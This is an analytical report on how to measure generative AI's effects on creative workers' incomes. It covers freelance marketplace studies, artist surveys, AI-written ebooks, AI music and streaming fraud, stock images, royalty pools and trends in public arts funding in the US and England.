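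Payroll counts also miss work that moves to freelancers. In New York City, employment in creative industries has fallen by about 6% since 2019, while the number of self-employed creative workers has risen by 12% (Frishberg, 2026, *NYC's creative workers are increasingly self-employed, report says*). When a designer loses a staff job at a magazine and then works for it as a contractor, the payroll figures show a lost job, but the magazine is still paying for human work, though probably without health insurance or holidays. If it later replaces the contractor with AI, the payroll figures don't change.

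The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates the country's GDP, ended its arts and culture account in February 2026, according to *Why Did the US Stop Tracking Its Trillion-Dollar Creative Economy?* (Córdova, 2026). Anyone comparing later years with earlier ones will have to define the sector using other statistics.

Job advertisements are more up to date than payrolls but easier to misread, partly because not every advertisement leads to a hire. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* reports that American postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026. Adobe sells AI tools to these professionals, and seven months is too short to distinguish a recovery from seasonal hiring.

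### Freelance marketplaces

On websites such as Upwork, clients advertise small projects and freelancers bid for them. Clients can quickly switch to AI without laying anyone off, so if freelancers lose work to AI, the loss should appear in data from these sites earlier than in payroll data.

In *The Art in Artificial Intelligence*, Vu and Laghaei (2026) estimate that 36% of Canada's creative-sector workers are in jobs that are highly exposed to AI and where it is more likely to replace tasks than assist with them, compared with 29% of all workers. They argue that freelancers are especially vulnerable because much of the harm will probably come from clients using AI themselves, particularly where mistakes matter little, as in a flyer for a café. These predictions are based on job descriptions and 2021 census data, so they need checking against what clients actually did.

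Three studies cover the first years after ChatGPT's release. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed freelancers on Upwork, while Demirci and colleagues (2025) and Teutloff and colleagues (2025) counted job postings. The table combines the account by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues with overall figures for Demirci's study from *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026).

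| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui | Freelancers' work histories before and shortly after ChatGPT's release | Freelancers in less exposed occupations | Writing services: 2% fewer jobs a month and 5% lower earnings |
| Demirci | Postings before and after the release of ChatGPT and the image generators | Postings for work needing more manual skill | Automatable writing and coding down 21%, image creation down 17% |
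| Teutloff | About 3 million postings, January 2021 to September 2023 | The trend expected without ChatGPT | Writing and translation down 20 to 50% |

Demirci's figure of 21% is an average across quite different kinds of work. Writing fell by 30%, software and web development by 21%, and engineering by 10%.

All of these falls are relative. If the comparison postings rise from 100 to 110 while writing postings fall from 100 to 87, writing postings end up 21% below where they would have been had they kept pace (87 ÷ 110 = 0.79), but clients have posted only 13% fewer writing jobs. The difference matters because total demand was still growing in Teutloff's data.

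AI can also affect the comparison group. Writers who lose work may bid for jobs in that group and push down its earnings, which hides part of the loss in writing. Clients who save money on text may spend it on other freelance work, which raises the comparison group's earnings and makes the fall in writing look too large.

Hui's 2% and Demirci's 21% are less contradictory than they seem. Writers can bid for other projects when their usual work becomes scarce, so demand for writing may fall much more than the average writer's monthly total. Those writers may still be worse off if the new work takes longer or suits their skills less.

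Average pay per job can also be misleading, because it can rise while total spending falls. Demirci found that the remaining postings were more complex and better paid. Suppose clients post eight simple jobs at 100 each and two difficult ones at 500 each, spending 1,800 in total, or 180 per job. If they then use AI for four of the simple jobs, average pay rises to 233 but total spending falls to 1,400.

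Hui studied the image generators Midjourney and DALL·E 2 and found losses in design and image editing similar to those in writing. Liu and colleagues (2023) found less disruption in image work, but they measured the effect of ChatGPT, which produced only text at its release. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) presents these findings as a contradiction, but designers could well have been largely unaffected by ChatGPT and lost work to the image generators.

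A good reputation gave freelancers limited protection. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations did no better than the rest. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues caution that Hui's results for high-quality workers weren't always statistically significant. They also describe a study of a logo design contest website. When the site introduced an automatic logo generator, many lower-tier designers left, while higher-tier designers stayed in the more complex contests. The difficulty of the work may therefore have mattered more than the designer's rating.

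### Freelance demand up to mid-2026

The marketplace studies measured the effects of the first versions of ChatGPT and the early image generators, and current tools are far more capable. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) have the newest large dataset, which runs to June 2026, in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI and freelancing go well together.

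Even so, their figures for writing are bad. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, postings for content writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. The decline then continued, as the shares of all postings show:

| Category | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
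| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Art and illustration also lost a little ground, 0.14 of a percentage point.

A category's share of job postings can grow even as its number of postings falls. If total postings fell from 1,000 to 800 while video's share rose from 8.6% to 10%, video postings would fall from 86 to 80. This could have happened on Upwork, where total postings fell between 2023 and 2025. Someone deciding whether video editors need help would need to ask the platform for the number of postings and the amounts clients paid.

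Chin and colleagues also checked whether the kinds of work people do most with ChatGPT are losing share on Upwork. The pattern held in 43 of 63 categories, where either ChatGPT use was heavy and the share fell, or use was light and the share rose. The other 20 showed the opposite. Without a comparison group, the pattern can't show how much of the change AI caused, but it makes a general slump in freelancing a poor explanation for the collapse in content writing.

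Fixed-price projects that involve AI have budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month. But the freelancers who get this work may not be the ones who lost work writing blog posts. Chin and colleagues cite research showing that freelancers exposed to AI try to move to higher-value contracts, but that skills specific to their old field can hold them back.

Artists' use of AI is also poor evidence that it has left them better off. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Ten of the 11 in design and media used AI tools, and seven of the 11 said AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people. One said AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. The sample is too small to show how common such losses are, but it shows that the same person can benefit from AI and lose clients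 to it. Adobe's finding that 84.8% of American creative professionals feel positively about AI is compatible with many of them losing work.

### What artists report

Almost half of the British illustrators surveyed in 2026 by their professional body, the Association of Illustrators, had lost work to AI, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). Respondents also described tighter budgets, changed briefs and pressure on how they work.

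The true share of British illustrators who have lost work may be lower than almost half, because people who have lost work have more reason to answer a questionnaire about it. This is called self-selection. Suppose an association has 10,000 members and 2,000 of them have lost work to AI. If 30% of those 2,000 respond but only 10% of the others do, the association receives 600 answers from members who lost work and 800 from members who didn't. Then 43% of respondents would have lost work, compared with 20% of all members.

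Surveys of members may also understate losses by missing the worst ones, because illustrators who have given up and let their membership lapse don't receive the questionnaire. An association can't tell whether this error is larger than the opposite one unless it knows who didn't respond.

Respondents may also be wrong about why they lost work. A client who stops calling seldom explains why, and an illustrator who has read a lot about AI may assume the client is using it. The client might instead have run out of money or hired another illustrator. If the client hired another illustrator, illustrators as a group have lost nothing, but a survey that counts only losses would miss the second illustrator's gain.

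Creative UK, a British industry body, found that 66% of creative freelancers had less work than in 2020, but only a little over a fifth blamed generative AI, according to Critical Playground's *The Cultural Economy Under Pressure*. If the survey had asked only about work or only about AI, readers might have blamed AI for the whole downturn or underestimated how large it was.

Surveys nevertheless capture changes that payrolls and job postings miss. Much illustration work comes from repeat clients who never advertise, so their departure wouldn't show up in marketplace data. A client may also keep commissioning but mention AI while negotiating and offer 300 instead of 500, which cuts the illustrator's fee by 40% without changing the number of jobs. Surveys can also record changes in briefs, such as a publisher sending an illustrator an AI picture to repair instead of commissioning a new one.

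An association of authors, translators, musicians or voice actors could get much better evidence at moderate cost by surveying a random sample of members, including recently lapsed ones, and following up with those who don't reply. Before mentioning AI, it should ask members how many commissions they had and how much they invoiced in each of the last three years. It should repeat the questions to the same people every year. With their permission, it could check the answers against tax or royalty records, much as Humlum and Vestergaard linked their surveys to official records.

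### Which occupations show the clearest losses

| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll counts (Otis College, Palmedo and colleagues) | Staff jobs lost, by industry and place | Lost freelance work, or whether AI was the cause |
| Household surveys (Makridis) | Earnings and hours, including those of freelancers | Small effects, or the effects of tools newer than the data |
| Marketplace studies reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Early changes in demand for particular tasks | Work from clients who don't advertise, or freelancers' total income |
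| Recent Upwork postings (Chin and colleagues) | Which kinds of work are gaining or losing share in 2026 | How much of the change AI caused |
| Artists' surveys (Ocula) | Lower fees, changed briefs and lost private clients | How common losses are, if respondents select themselves |

The clearest losses are among freelance writers of routine commercial text. Several research teams using comparison groups found these losses soon after ChatGPT's release, and the decline was still under way in 2026.

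Besides Teutloff's result on translators, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study in which freelance translators completed fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers gained. Before ChatGPT, Google had moved Google Translate to a better translation method, a few languages at a time. Routine translation jobs for the languages that had switched fell by 13 to 20%, but jobs that called for creative rewriting didn't. More recent marketplace data on translators would show whether these creative jobs have declined now that the tools are much better.

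There is good evidence that illustrators and graphic designers lost work on marketplaces early on, and a great deal of testimony about losses since, but their share of Upwork postings has barely changed in the last year. They have probably lost mainly simple, cheap commissions. The size of the loss across the profession is still unknown because so many of their clients never advertise the work.

Film and television workers have lost far more jobs than any of these groups is known to have lost, but the evidence that AI is the cause is weaker. A ministry that wanted to help them would have to consider the end of the streaming boom and the move of production abroad, and a charge on AI companies would reverse neither. The effect on voice actors and session musicians is even harder to assess because none of the payroll or marketplace studies separates them from other workers. Their unions and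 collecting societies hold contracts and payment records that could settle the question.

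## Measuring competition for sales and attention

A self-published novelist has no employer and few clients, so payroll counts and job postings cannot show how AI affects the novelist's income. That income depends on how often readers choose the novelist's books from a fast-growing catalogue. Musicians who live on streaming royalties and photographers who sell through image libraries are in the same position. The useful evidence for all three groups is how many works AI has added, whether anyone buys them, and whether those buyers would otherwise have paid for human work.

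### How many books AI has added

Amazon listed about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted them for *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* by searching Amazon's catalogue month by month in 30 categories. Travel grew most, with nine times as many new titles in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022. US copyright registrations for books show no comparable rise up to 2024, because many self-published authors never register. An official who relied on registrations would have missed the increase.

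Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to find out how much of the growth came from AI. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third.

| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI text | Books without it | Estimated gain to readers from the AI books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | 1.29 million | – |
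| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 7.2% |

Nearly all the growth came from books with AI text, while the number of other books changed little.

Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel measured each book's popularity by its number of reader ratings, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. This measure is rough; in older data, its correlation with sales was about 0.6 seven months after publication. Among books in the same category and month, those with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than the rest.

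Much of the gap in ratings between AI books and human books reflects who uses AI, since newcomers and less successful authors were the most likely to use it. In eight narrow categories where Reimers and Waldfogel could follow individual authors, the AI books of 2025 drew 78% fewer ratings than other books, but only about 29% fewer than other books by the same author. The gap between AI and human books also narrowed every year from 2023 to 2025.

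The average popularity of new books fell as the AI books arrived, but readers could still find more books worth reading. In a typical category and month, the 200 most popular new books were no more popular than before, while lower-ranked books were more popular than books of the same rank had been. For example, the 500th most popular new title had more readers than the 500th did in 2021.

### Why readers can gain while authors lose

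Economists call the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay consumer surplus. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it with a standard model of choice, in which the surplus from a set of books is proportional to

ln(1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ))

Here δ is a book's appeal, inferred from its ratings, and the sum runs over all the books on offer. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely books substitute for one another. If σ is near 1, a new book mostly takes readers from other books, whereas if it is near 0, the new book mostly attracts people who wouldn't otherwise have bought one.

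Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443, which they had estimated in earlier work. The AI books slightly more than doubled the number of new titles in 2025. If they had been as appealing as the other books, the formula would have given a gain of roughly 50%. It gave 7%, because most of them had few readers.

The 7% applies to the benefit from one year's new releases, though readers can also choose from every older book. It depends on σ, falling to 3% if σ is 0.75 and rising to 10% if σ is 0.25. The formula can't produce a loss, because each added book increases the sum and the formula leaves out the time readers spend sorting through bad books, so only the size of the gain is a finding.

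The estimate has also changed a lot. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel compared the books of 2023–25 with those of 2020–22 and put the gain at 21%. By May, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gave about 5% for the same comparison. The current figure comes from comparing each year's full list of books with the same list minus its AI books. A small gain is a fair reading of these results, but the estimate has changed too much for the exact number to be a sound basis for policy.

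Readers can gain while authors lose. Suppose 100 romance novels together sell 1,000 copies a month at 4 each, bringing in an average of 40 per novel. AI adds 200 more novels. A hundred buyers each switch to an AI novel because they like it better, and 50 people who would have bought nothing also buy one.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | 100 | 300 |
| Copies sold | 1,000 | 1,050 |
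| Revenue per novel, all novels | 40 | 14 |
| Revenue per novel, human novels | 40 | 36 |

No reader is worse off, and 150 are better off. Human authors earn 10% less per novel. Average earnings per novel across all novels fall by 65%, mostly because the new novels sell so little. That average therefore greatly overstates the human authors' loss.

### What happened to revenue per book

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses revenue data, which Reimers and Waldfogel lacked. One of the five biggest publishers gave the researchers daily Amazon sales data. They studied 14,419 self-published ebooks in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026, and ran the full text of each through a newer version of Pangram.

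| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books covered | All Amazon ebook categories, fiction and non-fiction | Self-published genre fiction |
| Text tested | 1,000-word preview | Whole book |
| Counted as an AI book | Any AI text detected | More than 25% of passages flagged |
| Measure of success | Ratings, adjusted for age | Daily sales and revenue |
| Books that hardly sell | Included | Mostly excluded |

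Testing the whole book is better than testing a preview, which can miss AI text in later chapters. But it also makes it easier to wrongly exclude a human-written book from the "no AI text" group, because one flagged passage is enough to remove it. If each novel has 200 passages and the detector wrongly flags 0.04% of them, about 8% of entirely human novels would end up in the group with a little AI text. These errors matter much less for the group with more than 25% AI text.

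Books above that threshold made up 20% of the sample but earned only 11% of launch revenue, counted from pre-orders to 90 days after release. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Some sold very well. One pen name's eight titles brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's cut, and the highest-earning book sold 80,431 copies in a year.

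Others make up for weak sales with volume. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report that Coral Hart, the romance novelist with 21 pen names, sold about 50,000 copies of more than 200 novels in a year. That is around 250 copies per novel, which may be a good return if a novel takes a day to write, though it would be a poor one if it took months.

In the study's sample, 19.2 times as many titles were selling in early 2026 as in early 2023, but they brought in only 8.9 times as much money, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. This is weak evidence of dilution, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book in it was new in early 2023, but most were old by early 2026, and old books usually sell less.

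In a hypothetical market without AI, authors release 1,000 novels every quarter, and each novel earns 100 in its first quarter, 30 in its second and 10 in every later one. A researcher who counts only novels released since the study began would find 1,000 titles earning 100,000 in the first quarter and 13,000 titles earning 240,000 in the 13th. Revenue per title would fall from 100 to about 18, although nothing about the market had changed.

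Chakrabarty and colleagues have a better test, which compares books over the same launch period. Launch revenue per book that sold was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books with no AI text. Neither the books' ages nor unsold AI books lowering the average can explain this, so it is evidence that human authors are earning less per book.

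Whether AI caused the fall is less certain. Revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, and then fell in 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that human books gained in only one genre, fantasy and horror, which AI reached latest and least. That 35% gain is consistent with dilution, but a change in fashion could also explain a gain in one genre out of eight. Books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the sample where AI was rare and 63% where it was common. Part of that difference would appear even if books with AI text sold no better, because there were more of them.

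Human books' lead over AI books was also smaller in genres with more titles in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, and authors are paid from a shared fund, so dilution should be strongest there. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't treat this as proof either, because the genres differ in other ways.

They also measured how much of each bestseller consists of rare phrases, defined as runs of five or more words that appear in at most five books in Google's index and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. The average was 42% for AI bestsellers, 37% for bestsellers with no AI text and 19% for prize-winning or shortlisted fiction. AI bestsellers therefore seem to compete by offering more of what genre readers already buy, though human genre authors do much the same. Sharing these phrases doesn't show that one book copied another.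 The revenue results may matter more in court, where judges have asked for evidence of market dilution.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that human books drew about as many ratings as before and that authors active before ChatGPT released more books from 2024. Both findings can be consistent with the fall in revenue. Ratings wouldn't reflect a price cut, and losses in genre fiction may not show up in an average over every kind of book. Authors may also publish more because they are earning less. An author who goes from two novels a year to three, and earns 30% less on each, makes 5% more money for 50% more books. Neither study followed the total yearly income of authors who don't use AI, which a funder would want to know.

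### AI music and fake listeners

Upload counts are an even less reliable measure of competition in music. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks get only 1 to 3% of streams, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Since the summer, Deezer has also been deleting AI tracks that nobody has played for six months (PCWPlus, *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*), so many of these uploads will be removed without ever being played.

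Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. In the usual scheme, someone uploads many tracks and has software play them from accounts they control to collect royalties. AI makes this easier to hide because it can generate enough tracks to spread the plays thinly. A million plays of one unknown song look suspicious, but spread over 10,000 songs they come to only 100 each.

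Deezer's figures depend on its own detector, which it sells to other companies, and any AI track the detector misses counts as human. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so listening to AI tracks is probably higher on services that recommend them. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. That figure shows how many people AI music has reached, but it includes anyone with just one such track in a library of 500.

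### How a royalty pool divides the money

Streaming services commonly pay by the pro-rata method. They put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to each track's share of all streams. If AI tracks get a share *s* of the streams, the owners of human-made tracks receive

human income = pool × (1 − *s*)

If a service has a fixed pool of 100 million euros to divide, it can exclude AI tracks from payment in two ways. It can remove their streams from the total before dividing the pool, or leave those streams in the total and keep the money they would have earned.

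| AI share of streams | AI tracks paid | AI streams removed from the total | Service keeps the AI tracks' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 million | 100 million | 99 million |
| 10% | 90 million | 100 million | 90 million |
| 30% | 70 million | 100 million | 70 million |

A collecting society negotiating to exclude AI tracks from payment should therefore ask who will receive the withheld money, because musicians gain nothing if the service keeps it.

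Human income can fall even if people listen to as much human music as before. Suppose they play human tracks 9 billion times a year, and those tracks at first earn the whole 100 million, or about 1.1 cents a play. If bots then add 1 billion plays of AI tracks, the rate drops to 1 cent and human income to 90 million. Fraud therefore matters more in a pro-rata system than in an ordinary shop, where a fraudster who bought their own records would be using only their own money.

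Deezer excludes the manipulated streams it detects from royalty payments. If AI tracks get 2% of its streams, the middle of its range, and 85% of those are fraudulent, removing the fraud leaves 98.3% of the original streams. Human tracks account for 98 of those 98.3 percentage points, so their owners receive about 99.7% of the royalties. If only half the AI streams were fraudulent, they would receive about 99%. On these figures, AI currently costs the owners of human recordings between 0.3% and 1% of their Deezer royalties, plus whatever they lose to undetected fraud.

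The loss may be uneven. Musicians who record piano pieces for sleeping or studying could lose a large part of their audience to AI even if the total audience for human musicians barely changes. Deezer could test this by publishing the AI share of streams by genre.

Excluding genuine streams of AI tracks is more contentious than excluding fraudulent ones. If AI tracks had 30% of genuine streams, removing them from the total would move 30 million a year from the people who made those tracks to the people who made other music. Human musicians would earn more unless the pool shrank by 30% or more, for instance because subscribers left for a service with more AI music. Whether this is fair depends partly on how much the AI tracks derive from the recordings used to train the models.

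### Stock images

The clearest evidence that AI products take sales from human ones comes from stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license for adverts and articles. In December 2022 a large image platform announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The platform banned AI images from "editorial" content, which includes pictures of real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses this ban for a difference-in-differences comparison.

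The study treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market. Searches such as "tennis ball" return mostly images that the new policy covered. Searches for 395 brand names, such as Starbucks, return mostly editorial images and served as the comparison group. The estimates below are converted from the study's main results and start in the seventh month after the announcement.

| Effect of admitting AI images | All images | Images made without AI |
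|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | −20% |
| Artists adding images each month | +89% | −22% |
| Images sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images that sold | −4.8 percentage points | −5.6 percentage points |
| Variety of new images | about +6% | about −4% |

The paper's introduction gives smaller figures, 78% for new images and 39% for sales. These are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, which understate large increases when read as percentages. A coefficient of 0.786 means that the number of images was multiplied by e^0.786, or 2.19, an increase of 119%.

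Because the platform charges the same price for every image and pays artists a fixed 33%, a fall in sales reduces their income fairly directly. A drop of about a third is much larger than anything Deezer's figures imply for musicians. Buyers of stock images want a picture for a practical purpose, and few are fans of a particular photographer.

Buyers seem to have benefited. Goldberg and Lam measured quality by training a model on sales from before AI arrived to predict how likely an image was to sell. The predicted chance rose by about half a percentage point, from an average of 49.4%. Quality also rose slightly among the human-made images, probably because weaker artists left. This measure is based on what sold in the past, so it is weak evidence about originality.

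To measure variety, they turned each image into a list of numbers describing its content and used those numbers to calculate how much each month's images differed from one another. Variety increased overall because AI artists made pictures unlike those already on sale, although the human-made images became a little more alike. The introduction gives the increase as 28 to 35%, far more than the main results support.

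Output made without AI fell by about 17% in markets for pictures of people and 23% in other markets, though the difference is only weakly significant. The platform requires a signed release from anyone recognisable, which is awkward for AI-generated faces. In small niche markets, production shifted almost completely to AI.

Not all the falls in the right-hand column represent people who lost their living. An artist who switched to making AI images disappears from the count of artists working without AI, as Reimers and Waldfogel noted in the January version of their paper. Photographers who switched from photographing tennis balls to Starbucks cups would also have enlarged the comparison group and made the loss look too large. Goldberg and Lam got similar results with a comparison group chosen to reduce this problem. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026)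 found that illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, uploaded less where AI competition was heavier.

The image data end in early 2024, when image generators were much worse than they are now. They also cover only buyers who still came to the platform. A café owner who makes a picture with ChatGPT instead does not appear in them, so the total loss of human sales is probably larger than the data show.

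### The 2028 projections

UNESCO, the UN's culture agency, has repeated a projection of far larger losses, in which AI could cost music creators 24% of their revenue and audiovisual creators 21% by 2028. The figures come from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' collecting societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. Deezer, which took part in the study, rounds the music figure to "nearly 25%" and puts it at up to 4 billion euros.

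If a loss of 4 billion equals 24% of revenue, creators would otherwise have earned about 16.7 billion. That baseline is itself a forecast, so the 24% is not a fall from today's income. For example, if music creators' income would have grown from 100 today to 125 in 2028, losing 24% of it would leave 95, which is only 5% below today's level. Taking 24% off today's income would wrongly give 76.

The size of the loss then depends on how much AI output earns and how much of that money would have gone to people:

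loss = AI revenue × share of it taken from human creators

The share of AI revenue that comes at the expense of human creators is 100% in a fixed royalty pool, because every euro paid to an AI track reduces what is left for the others. It can be much lower in a growing market. Goldberg and Lam's estimates imply that for every 100 images sold before, the platform later sold about 148, of which 68 were human-made and 80 were made with AI. Human artists lost 32 sales while AI artists gained 80, so the share was roughly 40%. At that rate, AI output would have to earn 60% of what human creators would have earned without it to reduce their revenue by 24%, compared with 24% if the share were 100%.

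If music creators earned only from streaming, a 24% loss would require AI tracks to reach 24% of paid streams by 2028. Their share on Deezer is about 0.3%, excluding fraudulent streams and using the same assumptions as before, so it would have to grow 80-fold in about two years. That looks unlikely on a service that does not recommend AI tracks. But composers also earn from background music for adverts, shops and videos, where buyers behave more like buyers of stock images, and losses there could come much faster.

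Streaming shares are of little help in assessing the 21% figure for audiovisual work. Screenwriters and directors rely on being hired, so the figure depends on how many commissions producers will give to AI. Video tools have improved too quickly for older data to establish that number.

"At risk" also describes what could happen if nothing is done, and one possible response is licence fees, which CISAC's members would collect. The projection is best treated as a scenario to check against actual payments. A collecting society can do this by separating streaming from background music in its accounts and comparing each year's payments per member with its pre-AI forecast. If payments for background music are falling well short while streaming royalties hold up, composers for adverts and shops need help sooner than recording artists do.

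## Checking what has happened to public funding

Public money for culture has fallen in real terms since 2022 in the United States, and probably in England too. The usual explanations are the end of pandemic relief, slow growth in tax revenue and the rising cost of other services, rather than AI. But AI can still harm publicly funded work when grants are steady, for example by reducing a theatre's other income or by leaving its funder with more applications than it can handle.

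### The global figure

Governments spend on average less than 0.6% of GDP directly on culture, according to UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026). In developed countries the share has been flat or falling since 2014, apart from a brief rise in 2020, when governments supported venues during the pandemic. In developing countries it has risen since 2018 but is still less than half the share in developed countries. Botswana, for example, raised its budget for culture and the arts by nearly 59% in 2024.

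These spending data stop in 2022, too early to show any effect of AI. They show that spending in developed countries began to fall before AI could have affected it.

The figure also leaves out tax relief, which some governments increasingly use instead of grants. In the United Kingdom, the value of tax credits for film, theatre and other creative work grew by 649% between 2009–10 and 2022–23. Since 2017–18 they have cost more than the culture ministry's core funding of cultural organisations. So a country that moved money from grants to tax relief would appear to have cut its support.

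Differences in definition can also mislead. *Arts Council England*, Hodge's review of England's main arts funder for the UK government, puts British public spending on culture in 2022 at 0.25% of GDP. The Art Newspaper (2024) reported 0.46%, against an average of 0.74% in other European countries. Hodge counts only "cultural services", and the higher figure probably includes broadcasting. Comparing Hodge's 0.25% with the 0.74% average would suggest that Britain spends a third as much as other European countries as a share of GDP, but the like-for-like figure is closer to 60%.

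### Adjusting for inflation and population

The real change in a budget is

real change = (1 + cash change) ÷ (1 + inflation) − 1

English councils spent 23% less per head on museums in cash terms in 2022–23 than in 2009–10, or 42.1% less after inflation, according to the Museums Association's *Councils spend 23% less per head on museums*. The two figures imply that prices rose by about 33% (0.77 ÷ 1.33 = 0.579), so the cash figure understates the real-terms cut by almost half.

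Funding can also rise in dollars but fall after inflation. *State Arts Agency Legislative Appropriations Preview, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from NASAA, the association of American state arts agencies, projects a 2.5% increase in what states give their arts agencies and notes that inflation exceeds 4%. At exactly 4% inflation, funding would fall by 1.4% in real terms (1.025 ÷ 1.04 − 1).

A taxpayer who wants to know what the government gave up to pay for culture should adjust the funding for general inflation. An orchestra that wants to know how many players its grant will pay for should adjust the grant for wage growth instead, because of cost disease.

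### The United States after pandemic relief

American public arts funding comes from the federal National Endowment for the Arts and from state and local governments. The table gives state and local funding per person in cash, from a series published by the LA County Department of Arts and Culture (2026).

| Fiscal year | State | Local |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.10 | $2.38 |
| 2022 | $2.48 | $2.49 |
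| 2023 | $2.93 | $3.33 |
| 2024 | $2.25 | $2.57 (estimate) |
| 2025 | $2.04 | $2.34 (estimate) |

State funding in 2025 was 30% below its 2023 level, 18% below 2022 and 85% above 2019, so whether it appears to have fallen or risen depends on the base year. The peak came from one-off pandemic relief, which makes 2019 the best base year for judging the long-term level, though inflation since then has offset part of the increase.

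The local estimates for 2024 and 2025 aren't independent evidence of a decline. Local agencies hadn't fully reported their spending, so Rhoads and Rhee, in *Public Funding for the Arts 2025*, reduced the last local total by the percentage that state funding fell. The estimates would show a cut even if cities had raised their arts budgets.

State figures for the latest year are also uncertain. NASAA's *State Arts Agency Revenues, Fiscal Year 2026* reported a 5.9% fall in total state funding, or about 8% after inflation. The whole fall came from line items, which are sums that legislatures send through the arts agency to a named recipient. Florida and Missouri accounted for about 86% of the drop in line items. Without line items, funding rose by 2.6% to $572.9 million, just ahead of the 2.4% inflation forecast. By July 2026, however, NASAA had revised the 2026 figure to $552.1 million. If the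 2025 figure is still the $558.5 million first reported, the 2.6% rise becomes a 1.1% fall. Changes of a few percent are therefore unreliable until the figures are final.

For 2027, NASAA blames tight state budgets on slow revenue growth, uncertain federal funding and the cost of health care and education. It mentions technology only in its note on Maine, where the arts budget rose by 8.3% and includes money to study technology's impact on artists. That small addition to arts spending is the only visible effect of concern about technology.

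The federal dispute is political. The Endowment has received $207 million a year since 2024, so inflation has reduced what it can buy. President Trump proposed abolishing it in his 2027 budget, according to ArtPride New Jersey, an advocacy group. A House committee proposed $135 million, a 35% cut, in a vote that NASAA (2026) reported in August. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill in November. Meanwhile, a temporary law keeps the Endowment at $207 million until 11 December 2026, NASAA (2026) reported in September.

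### England's councils and central government

English councils provided 51% of public funding for culture in 2022–23, according to Hodge. Central government grants provided 32%, the National Lottery 11% and tax relief 7%. If councils cut their funding by a tenth, central grants would have to rise by 16% to make up for it. A minister can therefore announce an increase in central grants in a year when total public funding falls.

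Between 2009–10 and 2022–23, spending per person fell in real terms by 18% at Arts Council England and by 48% at councils. *Local council arts spending is less than half of what it was* (Wood, 2026) reports research for the actors' union Equity, which found that English councils' arts spending fell by 61% between 2010 and 2024–25. The two studies cover different services, so the difference between 48% and 61% doesn't measure the fall since 2022. Equity's figures are also approximate. The losses it gives for England, Wales and Scotland add up to about £715 million a year, but its total for Britain fell by £651 million.

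The Local Government Association's *LGA infographics reveal fragmented culture funding needs reform* attributes the squeeze on culture funding to rising demand for social care and homelessness services, and to a 24% real-terms fall in councils' core spending power since 2010–11. Most of this happened before generative AI was widely used. Scottish councils, which had access to the same AI tools, cut their arts spending by only 18%.

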